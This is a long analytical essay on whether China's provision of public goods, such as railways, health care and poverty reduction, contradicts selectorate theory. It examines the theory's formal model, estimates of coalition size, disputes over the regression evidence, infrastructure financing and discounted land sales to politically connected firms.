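# China's public goods as a problem for selectorate theory

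## What selectorate theory says a ruler with few supporters will do

Selectorate theory is an account of how political leaders keep power and how they spend public money to do so. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that how they do so depends on how many people they have to satisfy. A leader who needs millions of supporters does best by supplying things that benefit everyone, while one who needs a few dozen does best by paying them and neglecting the rest.

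China looks like a counterexample to selectorate theory. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without competitive national elections, and a small circle at its top chooses the country's leader. Yet China built railways and roads on a vast scale, had the largest fall in poverty on record and suppressed COVID-19 for almost three years. Whether this refutes the theory depends on exactly what the theory predicts and what China did. The answer also affects how we should expect Beijing to handle dangers such as those from advanced AI, where safety measures cost money and protect everybody.

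### Who matters to a leader

The theory sorts a country's residents into nested groups. The selectorate (S) is the people who have a say in choosing the leader and could join the leader's coalition. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A challenger wants the leader's post and tries to lure coalition members away.

These groups vary enormously in size, as *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) illustrates. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the ruling elite could replace any disloyal member of the coalition. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had universal suffrage, but his coalition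 was just the Republican Guard and his close kinsmen.

In China the people who matter to a leader hold posts in the party-state, which is the Communist Party and the government bodies it staffs and directs. Duckett and Wang (2017) describe its levels in *Why do Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods?* The party's General Secretary is at the top and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee with four to eight others. About 18 more people belong to the wider Politburo, and around 200 to the Central Committee, which meets less often and approves some of the decisions. One member of the Standing Committee is also Premier and heads the State Council, in effect the cabinet, whose ministries have agencies in every province, city and county. An official with a post anywhere in this structure, from a county party secretary to a minister in Beijing, is called a cadre (*ganbu*).

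### Two ways to pay for support

Private goods are rewards that only coalition members receive, such as contracts, posts and chances to take bribes. Public goods reach everyone in the country; the 2001 article lists national security, the rule of law, public health and education among them. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) uses a simple example to show how the number of supporters affects which kind a leader provides. A leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. With ten supporters, the leader can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. With fifty, each share is worth the same as the public good, and with more than fifty, supporters prefer the public good because each share is smaller than $20. A hundred supporters, for example, would get only $10 each.

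The size of the selectorate matters because it determines how easily a leader can replace a supporter. The theory assumes that leaders prefer some potential supporters to others, and that nobody knows a challenger's preferences until he is in office. A coalition member who helps a challenger take power may therefore be dropped afterwards. The larger the selectorate and the smaller the coalition, the less likely he is to keep his place. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the resulting reluctance to defect the loyalty norm. It lets the leader pay supporters less than a rival would offer and keep the difference as discretionary resources, which he can spend as he likes.

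At a Carnegie Council event on *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the popular version of the theory, Smith summarized the theory as five rules. A ruler should depend on as few people as possible, draw them from the largest possible pool, tax heavily, pay supporters, and never be kind to the public at supporters' expense. China's rulers seem to have broken the last rule for decades without suffering for it.

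There is some evidence that breaking the rule shortens a leader's time in power, but it is weaker than the rule suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared small-coalition leaders who delivered peace and exceptional income growth with small-coalition leaders who presided over thriving black markets. The good performers had a one-in-ten chance of lasting at least 13.5 years, compared with 19 years for the bad performers. But half of the good performers lasted at least five years, while half of the bad performers lasted at least four. Bad policy seems to help rulers stay in power only after they have already survived for a while.

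The same article discusses Leopold II, a favourite example among the theory's proponents. As king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, he answered to an elected government and backed public works, laws protecting women and children, and better schools. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally until 1908, he depended on a hired army of fewer than 20,000 men and ran a regime of slave labour that may have killed as many as ten million people. One man's character can hardly explain both records, so the article attributes the difference to the size of the coalition. That inference is a little hasty, since a foreign colony differs from a home country in more than coalition size, but the case illustrates the theory's strong claim that a ruler's decency or ideology should matter little.

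### The model step by step

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) gives a compact version of the mathematics. A coalition member who receives *g* units of public goods and *z* units of private goods values the package at √g + √z, so each further unit of either good adds less value than the one before. A unit of public goods costs *p*, however many people enjoy it. Giving one unit of private goods to each of the coalition's *W* members costs *W*. The leader therefore spends *pg* + *Wz* in total.

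The game has infinitely many rounds. In each round the leader and the challenger propose rival packages, and the leader falls if any coalition member changes sides. The challenger will offer to spend the whole revenue, *R*. He does best by devoting a share W/(W+p) of it to public goods, which makes the package worth √(R(W+p)/(pW)) to each member.

He can promise that for one round only. After it, he will settle on the *W* people he likes best, and a defector has just a W/S chance of being one of them. The leader already knows her favourites and can promise them private goods indefinitely. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much people value a reward one round from now relative to the same reward today. All future rounds together then weigh δ/(1−δ) times as much as the present one, and the leader survives if

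√g + √z + (δ/(1−δ))(1 − W/S)√z ≥ √(R(W+p)/(pW)).

The third term on the left is the loyalty norm in algebraic form: the future private goods that a member puts at risk by defecting. Writing k = 1 + (δ/(1−δ))(1 − W/S) shortens the condition to

√g + k√z ≥ √(R(W+p)/(pW)).

Because *k* is greater than 1, private goods count for more when they come from the leader than when they come from the challenger. *k* grows with the size of the selectorate.

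If revenue is fixed at *R* and the leader permanently chooses the cheapest package that meets the condition, then √g/√z = W/(pk). The leader spends (W+p)/(W+pk²) of revenue in total, including W(W+p)/(W+pk²)² on public goods. The results for p = 100 and δ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | k | Revenue spent | Revenue spent on public goods | Revenue the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
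| 10 | 1,000 | 1.99 | 27% | 0.7% | 73% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 47% | 2% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 90% | 73% | 10% |

The ten people who could topple the leader let her keep 73% of the money because they would probably lose their private goods later if they defected. If revenue is 1,000, the challenger's package is worth 10.49 to each member and the leader's only 5.40. But with δ = 0.5, the whole future counts as much as the present, so staying loyal is worth twice 5.40, or 10.80. A defector gets 10.49 at once, then a one-in-a-hundred chance of private goods plus a small amount of public goods, together worth 0.31. That also totals 10.80, so the leader is paying exactly enough to keep members loyal.

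The two cases with ten supporters differ only in the size of the selectorate. When it grows from 20 people to 1,000, the share of revenue spent on public goods falls from 2% to 0.7%, and the share the leader keeps rises from 53% to 73%. This contradicts the intuition that a broader political class makes a government more public-spirited. The theory predicts that a ruling party with tens of millions of members will leave the public worse off and the leader freer if it only enlarges the pool of possible replacements.

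The figures depend on two simplifications. The more serious is that revenue is fixed. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's full model, public goods raise output and hence tax receipts, which gives even a leader with a handful of supporters a reason to provide some. The other is that the leader chooses her package once and for all. In the published version, she chooses afresh each round and takes her own future choices as given, which leads her to copy the challenger's mix of goods. Public goods then take 2.5%, 4.3% and 83% of revenue in the three cases, but total spending hardly changes and the ranking of the cases stays the same.

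### Five premises

Gallagher and Hanson (2013) make the fullest case that China does not fit the theory in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*. By the theory's logic, they argue, every Communist state should look like North Korea, with a narrow elite, heavy repression and little improvement in ordinary people's lives. The 2003 book gives China, Vietnam and North Korea identical scores for W and S, and the scores stay flat for nearly the whole period it covers. During that period, China went from decades of failed development to rapid growth, Vietnam did much the same, and North Korea stayed poor.

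Duckett and Wang see the puzzle in rural China, whose residents they place outside both the coalition and the selectorate. Yet between 2002 and 2009 the party-state launched subsidised medical schemes and pensions for these residents, and from 2006 it stopped taxing farming.

As an argument against the theory, this comes to five premises:

1. A small winning coalition means few public goods.
2. China's winning coalition is small.
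3. The things China provided are public goods in the theory's sense.
4. The state provided them, and in unusual amounts.
5. Nothing inside the theory accounts for this.

If all five hold, the theory gets China wrong. A defender has to break only one of them.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, even as a reading of the model, because a coalition is small in the formulas only relative to *p*, the price of public goods. With the same ten supporters and selectorate of 1,000, cutting *p* from 100 to 1 raises public goods from 0.7% of revenue to 56%. A ruler with very few supporters may therefore provide many public goods that are cheap relative to their benefits. The premise applies to China's public goods only if those goods are expensive.

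The statistical support for the premise is also disputed. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the main regressions of the 2003 book. To separate the effect of coalition size (W) from that of democracy in general, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues had controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S left unexplained. This method attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, the coefficient on W for government spending changed from +2.32 to −4.47 (2,373 observations), so that larger coalitions went with lower spending. According to Gallagher and Hanson, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues conceded the error and produced new tests that again favoured their theory. On a smaller scale, *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* compared Hong Kong and Singapore and found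 that public goods increased with coalition size.

Clarke and Stone's result would remove China as an anomaly, but only by undermining selectorate theory. If coalition size has no effect of its own, there is no regularity for China to violate.

The second premise, that China's coalition is small, would look doubtful if there were signs that a General Secretary needs the support of many more people than sit in the Politburo, such as generals, provincial leaders or the heads of state firms. The theory would be even easier to defend if the coalition had grown shortly before public goods did. The sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) are both hard to measure because China chooses its leaders in secret.

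Whether China's achievements are public goods is a separate question, because most policies provide a mix of public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that defence protects everyone but also enriches contractors, and that the private share depends on whether a government puts the contracts out to bid or awards them to cronies. They also point to African governments that paid all farmers too little for their crops and then gave chosen farmers cheap loans and fertiliser. Infrastructure alone is not proof of public goods, since Leopold built roads in the Congo only where they helped to move rubber to market. The third premise would fail if China's railways served mainly to reward the people who built them, or if its schools and clinics turned away a large part of the population.

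Premise 4 makes two claims, and either could be false. First, households and private firms may have done much of what the government takes credit for. A family that leaves poverty because it is now allowed to sell its own crops has received something different from a family that receives a pension. Second, the amounts may be less unusual than they look. In the model, if the share of revenue spent on public goods stays fixed, a government whose revenue rises tenfold will provide ten times as much without caring any more about the public. The length of China's railway network is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence would be how much China provided compared with governments of similar means, or the share of its revenue it spent on public goods.

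Premise 5, that the theory has no answer to China's public goods, would fail if some part of the theory already predicts that a ruler with a small coalition will provide them. The two obvious reasons for such a ruler to do so are that public goods bring in tax revenue and that they can prevent revolts. But if fear of revolt explains China's clinics and pensions, the same mechanism must also explain why North Korea's rulers did not respond in the same way.

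### An outlier or a refutation

Even if every premise held, the argument would not settle how strongly China counts against the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described their measures of W and S as crude, good enough to test only the "central tendencies" of politics, and a claim about tendencies can hold despite exceptions. A regression covering more than a hundred countries gives China no more weight than Belgium, although about a fifth of humanity lives in China. Coalition size can also have an effect even in a country that provides far more public goods than its coalition size would suggest, because the same country might have provided still more with a larger coalition.

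The formal model, by contrast, concerns what any leader will do if its assumptions hold, so a single case that met all of them and came out otherwise would refute it. No real country meets them all. The model assumes, for example, that every member of the selectorate has the same tastes and that all coalition members count equally. China therefore cannot refute the model on its own, but the reason it departs from the prediction still matters. If the reason is luck or one unusually able leader, China is an outlier and only weak evidence against the theory. If the reason is a feature the theory treats as irrelevant, such as who sits in the coalition and what they want, and other countries with that feature depart in the same direction, then the theory is wrong about what drives the behaviour of rulers with few supporters.

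Gallagher and Hanson take the second view. They do not accept that China and Vietnam are mere outliers, and point out that South Korea and Taiwan also grew fast under narrow ruling groups. Their best evidence is that the same Chinese party, with the same scores for W and S, presided over both the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the growth that began two decades later. Because the scores did not change, they cannot explain the difference. The theory could still be a partial account that identifies a constant pull towards private rewards, which other forces sometimes overcome.

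Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors have not treated China as a special case. At the Carnegie Council in December 2011, he listed it among the countries that all work in the same way. He predicted that it would loosen politically under its next leader, because new leaders are easy to overthrow and can lower that risk by liberalising. Xi Jinping took over eleven months later, and the loosening did not happen. The prediction did not rest on coalition size, so its failure is little evidence about that part of the theory. But it suggests that the theory's creators, too, had trouble using it to predict what a Chinese leader would do.

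## How large are China's selectorate and winning coalition?

The second premise, that China's winning coalition is small, is plausible but hard to check. Formally, the Communist Party chooses its leader from the bottom up. Members elect delegates to local congresses, each congress elects delegates to the one above, and a national congress that meets every five years elects the Central Committee. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the General Secretary. In practice, most decisions come from the top. Party offices vet the delegates, and senior leaders agree on the new Politburo before the Central Committee votes on a list with one name for each post.

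| Group | Size | Part in choosing the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Party members | About 100 million | Vote for delegates at the lowest levels |
| National congress delegates (2022) | 2,296 | Elect the Central Committee |
| Central Committee (2022) | 205 full members and 171 alternates, who have no vote | Elects the General Secretary |
| Politburo (2022) | 24 | Its senior members settle the succession in private |
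| Standing Committee (2022) | 7 | Has the most influence over the succession |
| Central Military Commission (2022) | 7, including Xi Jinping | Commands the armed forces |
| Retired elders | Roughly 20 former Standing Committee members | No formal part |

Ordinary party members have almost no say in who leads China. At most, they vote for delegates to a congress several levels below the national one, usually from a list drawn up by their superiors, and a challenger for the leadership would gain nothing by courting them. But nearly every influential post is open only to party members, so a leader could draw new supporters from among them. The theory's definition of the selectorate combines having a say in choosing the leader with being eligible to join the coalition. Most party members are eligible but have almost no say, so China's selectorate is either a few hundred people or 100 million,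 depending on which part of the definition one stresses.

The choice of winning coalition matters even more. In the fixed-revenue model with δ = 0.5, p = 100 and the whole party as the selectorate, a leader who needs a bare majority of the Standing Committee, or four members, spends 0.3% of revenue on public goods. The share rises to 0.9% for a bare majority of the Politburo, 8% for the Central Committee and 60% for the congress. But a price of 100 is probably far too low for a country of 1.4 billion people. If a unit of public goods costs a million times as much as one person's unit of private goods, all four leaders spend less than 0.01% of revenue on public goods, while a leader who needed half the party's members would spend 93%. For expensive goods, then, China's coalition is small unless it is drawn from the party's mass membership.

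### Leaders who appoint their own electors

*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) traces the concept of the selectorate to a book about China, Susan Shirk's *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). Shirk described a system of "reciprocal accountability", in which the top leaders appoint the provincial officials, ministers and generals who sit on the Central Committee, and the Central Committee chooses the top leaders. She used this to explain how Deng Xiaoping's reforms survived opposition from the planners in Beijing. Reformist leaders signed contracts that let provinces keep part of their revenue and state firms keep part of their profits, and the officials who gained then supported further reform.

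The political scientist Dali Yang objected that Shirk neglected party elders and the military and relied too heavily on economic policy. The history of the 1980s supports him on the elders. Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989 both lost the post of General Secretary because Deng and other old revolutionaries turned against them, and the Central Committee approved the decisions afterwards. Deng never held the post. Yet Yang's correction changes the coalition's membership far more than its size, and adding a few dozen elders and generals would hardly alter the theory's prediction about expensive public goods.

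Gallagher and Hanson find just one notable change in the size of these bodies during the reform period, when the Standing Committee grew from seven members to nine in 2002. The rural medical schemes began that same year, but the larger committee is a weak explanation for them. If the whole committee is the coalition, adding two members raises public goods in the model only from 0.45% of revenue to 0.59%, even at the low price of 100. The party-state also kept the schemes after the committee went back to seven members in 2012.

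Shirk's account supports a better defence of the theory. If Mao Zedong could ignore the Central Committee and Deng could not, the real coalition grew between the famine and the reforms, even though no institution changed on paper. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Anyone who defends the theory this way must also predict that public goods would suffer if a later leader made the Central Committee irrelevant again.

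### China in the datasets

Researchers who compare many countries cannot study each succession in this detail, so they estimate W from things that are easier to observe. The index in the 2003 book adds 0.25 for each of four conditions: the regime is civilian, the executive faces competition for office, recruitment to the top post is open, and stable parties compete for power. The last three come from Polity, a database of political institutions. China's regime is civilian, and its recruitment counts as open because Polity includes selection by a party elite in that category. Its coalition therefore scores 0.5, the middle of the scale. Its selectorate scores 1, the maximum, because China has an indirectly elected legislature.

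The winning coalition index has only five possible values, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the population belongs to the coalition. A civilian hereditary monarchy would score 0.25. The selectorate index has three possible values. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, found that the two indexes contradict each other in 1,513 of 12,459 cases, where the winning coalition is larger than the selectorate that is supposed to contain it.

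The theory's creators have since replaced the index with one built from four items in Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that surveys country experts about political institutions (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*). The items are the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming parties, and whether a family, an army or a single party controls succession. They standardise the items, average them and rescale the result so that the lowest case in the data scores 0 and the highest 1. A one-party state scores poorly on all four items, so China must lie near the bottom.

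Bormann and colleagues instead define the winning coalition as every ethnic group with a place in the executive, and the selectorate as every group that does not suffer political discrimination. Han Chinese make up about 91% of China's population and dominate its government, so the winning coalition would include at least that share of the population. A landless Han labourer in 1960 would count as a member of Mao's coalition. The measure may suit countries where parties and patronage follow ethnic lines, but in China the division that matters is between a few thousand senior officials and everyone else.

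China's coalition is therefore medium-sized, tiny or enormous, depending on the dataset. Its size has no reason to change on any of the three measures in 1978, when Deng's reforms began, because a civilian party dominated by Han Chinese picked the leader and allowed no rivals both before and after that year. The measures did not capture whatever changed Chinese policy.

A fourth dataset measures more directly who actually holds power. In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) drew on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size and social make-up of the groups behind some 2,000 regimes since 1789. A group counts if it supports the regime and its withdrawal would substantially raise the chance that the regime falls. They found that coalitions in autocracies vary considerably in size and that institutions explain only part of the variation. This is a problem for both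 indexes built by the theory's creators, which infer coalition size from institutions.

The Knutsen data, however, concern support for a regime, while W concerns support for a leader. In 1989, for example, Zhao fell but the party stayed in power. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, explain that a support group can include people with no part in policymaking if the rulers rely on them or represent them. By that standard, urban professionals or state workers could count in China. They also report that larger coalitions go with fewer breakdowns through popular uprisings, but not with fewer through coups. A General Secretary might therefore need a handful of colleagues to keep his job and tens of millions of contented citizens to keep the party in power, which would give him a reason to provide public goods even if W is small.

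### Xi Jinping and the shrinking circle

Since taking over in 2012, Xi has weakened most of the people who might have constrained him. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the state presidency, and in 2022 he began a third term as General Secretary with a Standing Committee of allies. He went further with purges of the military. By the end of January 2026, five of the six generals who joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022 had lost their posts or come under investigation, including both original vice-chairmen, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia. Only 168 of the Central Committee's 205 full members attended its meeting in October 2025.

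Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would expect purges from a leader who worries about a coup, because in their theory such a leader shrinks the coalition, while one who is more afraid of the masses enlarges it. But dismissing a general does not reduce W if Xi depends just as much on the replacement. The purges are better evidence for the loyalty norm, since they show how easily he can replace even very senior supporters. The empty seats on the commission suggest that he needs fewer generals than his predecessors did, although they could also mean that he has run out of generals he trusts.

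None of this would change China's score in the 2003 index, because the regime is still civilian and a party elite still selects its leader. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), a later article by Gallagher and Hanson, questions whether W and S are useful concepts at all where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or do not matter. China comes close to that description, since its leader could remove his own term limit. Still, if W changed under Xi, it almost certainly fell, and the theory then predicts that public goods should have fallen too. But the campaign to end extreme rural poverty and the zero-COVID policy both came after 2012. Anyone who attributes Deng's reforms to a larger coalition has to explain why a smaller one under Xi did not reverse them.

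### The dispute over the statistics

How surprising China is also depends on how strongly coalition size affects public goods elsewhere. Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from the two central empirical chapters of the 2003 book. Once they controlled for democracy properly, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70 regressions. With a different measure of W/S, they found ten significant results against the theory, two in its favour and 17 insignificant ones.

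*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) replied with tests that controlled only for the elements of democracy that are not part of W, the measure of coalition size. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements.

Much of the disagreement is about what to control for. W and democracy have a correlation of 0.8 and share ingredients, such as competition for the top office. Controlling for all of democracy removes part of what the theory's creators mean by coalition size, while controlling only for the parts that W doesn't share attributes to W benefits that may come from elections for some other reason. For example, voters can punish a government for bad schools even if the theory is wrong about how many supporters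 the government needs. Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) added to the doubts, and Hanson and Gallagher cite it on the difficulty of measuring the theory's concepts.

China is best compared with other autocracies, but the 2003 index does little to distinguish them. Among countries with no competition for office, it separates only military from civilian regimes and open from closed recruitment. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) compared the V-Dem measure with eight standard indicators of regime type as predictors of 30 measures of government policy. The V-Dem measure generally fitted the data best, even among non-democracies alone. This is the best statistical evidence that coalition size matters among autocracies, but the best-fitting indicator may still leave most of the variation unexplained. The measure also relies on whether parties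 and election officials are independent, so among non-democracies it may reflect how much opposition a ruler tolerates.

### How unusual China's provision is

China's health outcomes are good for its income but not extraordinary. In World Bank figures for 2023, life expectancy is about 78 years in China, compared with about 77 in Malaysia and Türkiye, which have broadly similar incomes per person, 76 in Brazil, 75 in Mexico and 74 in Kazakhstan, another autocracy. China's lead is larger in infant mortality. About five in every thousand babies die before their first birthday, compared with roughly seven in Malaysia, eleven in Mexico and more than twelve in Brazil.

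Whether this contradicts the theory depends on which estimate of the coalition's effect one accepts. According to the 2003 book, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest adds nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy. If the effect is proportional, life expectancy in a country that scores 0.5 should be almost seven years lower than in an otherwise identical country with the highest score. China shows no sign of such a gap, and its life expectancy is higher than that of Mexico or Brazil, where leaders have to win competitive elections. But Clarke and Stone found that the estimate was more than four times too large. Their correction weakens the statistical support for the theory, but it also makes China less of an anomaly, because the expected shortfall drops to less than two years, which differences in diet or violent crime could easily hide.

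Other Communist states also do well on health. Vietnam has the same 2003 scores as China and reaches a life expectancy of about 75 on roughly a third of the income, and Cuba matches China at about 78. China was a more striking outlier before it grew rich. By 1980 its life expectancy was already in the mid-sixties, although it was one of the poorest countries in the world. Something that Communist governments share and W doesn't measure seems a more likely explanation for all this than one able leader or a lucky decade.

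China's social spending is ordinary. Its government spends about 3% of GDP on health, about the same as Mexico and well below Brazil's roughly 4.5%. It spends about 4% on public education, again close to Mexico and less than Brazil. Good health outcomes on a modest budget suggest that China concentrated on cheap measures such as vaccination and basic care. That fits the theory better than high spending would, since cheap public goods are compatible with a small coalition.

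China stands out for its investment, putting about 40% of GDP into buildings, equipment and infrastructure, compared with roughly a quarter worldwide. That total includes private factories and flats, and the public part is hard to isolate because local governments have borrowed heavily through companies they own, outside their official budgets. Still, no country of similar income comes close to the total, and the state directs a large share of it through its banks and firms. The strongest evidence against the theory therefore comes from construction, which also provides contracts, posts and chances to take bribes.

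## Public good or private reward: infrastructure and the hukou system

The third premise is that the things China provided are public goods in the theory's sense. Under economists' strict definition, a good is public if nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, as with national defence. A private good, such as a meal, meets neither condition. Club goods lie in between, because a provider can reserve them for members or paying customers, but one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for the others until the club gets crowded.

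By that definition, few of China's achievements are public goods. Railways require tickets, most expressways charge tolls, and a hospital bed serves one patient at a time. Selectorate theory's looser definition requires only that a good benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, for example, counts equal access to health care. The key question for the theory is whether a leader can confine a benefit to his coalition, because only then can he use it to buy loyalty.

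Yet the same study counts road construction as a private good because large building projects offer opportunities for graft. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared 119 Tanzanian districts after the 2005 election, using the runner-up's vote to measure the size of the coalition the ruling party needed in each. Districts with smaller coalitions spent a larger share of their budgets on roads, while those with larger coalitions had more clinics and more homes with electricity. If roads are private goods, China's expressways are what the theory predicts, and much of the puzzle disappears.

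But the study assumes this classification without testing it. A district may spend heavily on roads because contractors want the money or because residents lack roads, and the budget share looks the same either way. Electrification also needs contractors, yet the study treats it as a public good. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith concede that roads are partly public, since they help people find work and organise against the government. Whether China's infrastructure is a public good therefore depends on who gained from it and how much.

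### The boom and how China paid for it

China opened its first 350 km/h railway line, from Beijing to Tianjin, in 2008. According to Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026), it had more than 50,000 km of high-speed railway by the end of 2025. That is more than the rest of the world combined. The government plans to reach about 60,000 km by 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The expressway network is about two and a half times as long as the American interstates, at 199,000 km according to Xinhua's *China's expressway length reaches 199,000 km* (2026). Officials expected investment in transport to exceed 3.6 trillion yuan (about $510 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's transport sector registers steady growth, unleashes new momentum in 2025* (2025).

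The national railway company borrowed to build the main lines, often in partnership with provinces, and owes about 6 trillion yuan. Toll-road companies sold bonds that they repay from tolls. For most other projects, local governments relied on land. A city would take farmland from villagers and pay them compensation, which the law long tied to the value of the crops. It would then sell developers the right to use the land for several decades at a far higher price. A 1994 law barred local governments from borrowing, so they also set up companies, called local government financing vehicles, that borrowed against land the governments gave them. A new road or metro line raised the price of nearby land, which helped repay the loans as long as prices kept rising.

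Prices stopped rising in 2021. Land sales brought in 8.7 trillion yuan that year but only 4.9 trillion in 2024. By then, local governments' official debt had reached 47.5 trillion yuan. The International Monetary Fund put the debt of the financing vehicles at about 60 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, of which the finance ministry acknowledged only 14.3 trillion as hidden government debt. In November 2024 Beijing let local governments replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with cheaper official bonds over several years. Investment in expressways fell in 2025, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), analysts at the rating agency Dagong. Railway investment rose by 1.3% in the first nine months of 2026.

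Villagers who lost land for less than it was worth therefore paid part of the cost, and future taxpayers will pay another part. A good can be public even if it is paid for unfairly, but the way China financed its infrastructure makes the benefits look larger than they were.

### Who gained from the roads and railways

Passengers made 4.13 billion trips on China's railways in the first ten months of 2026, almost three per person, according to Xinhua's *China's railway network handles record 4.13 billion passenger trips* (2026). Frequent travellers made many of these trips, so the average is a poor guide to how many people never board a train. But the World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (2019) found that fares were about a quarter of those in other countries and that the trains attracted passengers from all income groups.

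The economic gains were real but uneven. *Evaluating China's Road to Prosperity* (Roberts, Deichmann and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the expressways had made China's real income about 6% higher in 2007 than it would have been without them. Governments tend to build roads to places that are already doing well, which is a common problem for such research. To avoid it, *On the Road* (Banerjee, Duflo and Qian, 2020) drew straight lines between historically important cities and compared counties near the lines with counties further away. The nearer counties had somewhat higher incomes per person but did not grow faster between 1986 and 2006.

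An expressway can raise the country's income while hurting some of the places along it. In *Trade Integration, Market Size, and Industrialization*, Faber (2014) found that industry grew more slowly in small counties that expressways crossed only because they lay between big cities than in similar counties without an expressway, probably because firms in the big cities could now supply them. This makes expressways a less than perfect public good, but they benefited whole cities at the expense of outlying counties, and most city residents have no influence over who leads China.

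*Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument that much of China's infrastructure building was wasteful. It compares planners' forecasts with the results for 95 Chinese road and rail projects from 1984 to 2008. Costs ran about 31% over budget on average, and they exceeded benefits in 55% of the projects for which Ansar and colleagues could estimate both.

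The World Bank was more favourable. In 2019 it estimated the economic return on the high-speed rail network, as it stood in 2015, at 8% a year, more than most countries require of such projects. The World Bank had helped to finance some of the lines, so it was not neutral. The two findings are compatible, however, because Ansar's sample ends just as high-speed construction began. Estimates based on a road's early traffic also undervalue roads that a fast-growing country builds ahead of demand.

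Even if Ansar and colleagues are right about the waste, the projects may not have been private rewards. They found that China's cost overruns were similar to those in rich democracies. If a small coalition were using construction to enrich its members, overruns should be clearly worse in China. Over-optimistic planning and local officials' hopes of promotion could produce unprofitable roads without anybody stealing.

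### Cheap land and favoured places

The clearest evidence of private rewards comes from land sales. *Busting the "Princelings"* (Chen and Kung 2019) examined over a million sales by local governments between 2004 and 2016 and found that firms linked to relatives of Politburo members paid 55% to 60% less than other buyers for comparable land. Provincial party secretaries who gave these discounts were 23% more likely to be promoted to national office. Both findings fit selectorate theory closely, since the discounts and promotions were private rewards for coalition members' families and the officials who helped them.

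The finding about prices has held up. In *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, Manso (2025) found that nearly a third of the records were exact duplicates, including half of those for the well-connected firms. Some referred to neighbouring plots of the same size, but many listed a single sale several times. Removing the duplicates reduced the discount relative to sales within 500 metres only from 57% to 55%. Manso could not recheck the link with promotions because the published data did not show which official had approved each sale.

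The discount also rose with political rank. In the corrected data for neighbouring plots, the coefficients imply a discount of about 44% for firms linked to ordinary Politburo members and about 64% for those linked to Standing Committee members. The theory predicts such a gap if Standing Committee members matter more to the leader. But firms linked to retired leaders got discounts just as large as firms linked to serving ones. Either the retired leaders still belonged to the coalition, as the events of the 1980s suggest, or local officials were cultivating useful families without instructions from the top.

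Xi's campaign against corruption reduced these discounts without ending them. Chen and Kung estimated that corruption fell by 32% to 43% in provinces where central inspectors arrived or where Xi appointed a new party secretary. In Manso's corrected data, the average discount was about 60% before the campaign and about 46% afterwards. The extra land that well-connected firms bought did not clearly shrink after 2012. The partial reduction in discounts fits a ruler with a strong loyalty norm, but it would also fit one who disliked corruption.

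These discounts were large, but they applied to only a small part of China's land. After duplicates are removed, firms linked to the Politburo account for about 9,800 of 820,000 sales, or 1.2%. Favours from local politicians were probably more common. Chang, in *Economic Benefits and Political Risks*, found that firms with ties to local politicians paid about 30% less in 2012 and 2013, because their patrons lowered the reserve price and kept competitors out of the auction. But a county official's friends are not members of the national winning coalition, and corruption at that level may drain money that the leader would prefer to control himself.

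Politicians also favour their home areas. In *Regional Favoritism*, Hodler and Raschky (2014) found in satellite images from 126 countries that a leader's home region shone more brightly at night while he was in office, especially where political institutions were weak. More detailed evidence comes from Communist Vietnam. In *One Mandarin Benefits the Whole Clan*, Do, Nguyen and Tran (2017) found that when an official was promoted, his ancestral commune got better roads, markets and water supplies. These communes had no political power, so the officials probably acted out of attachment to home rather than to win support.

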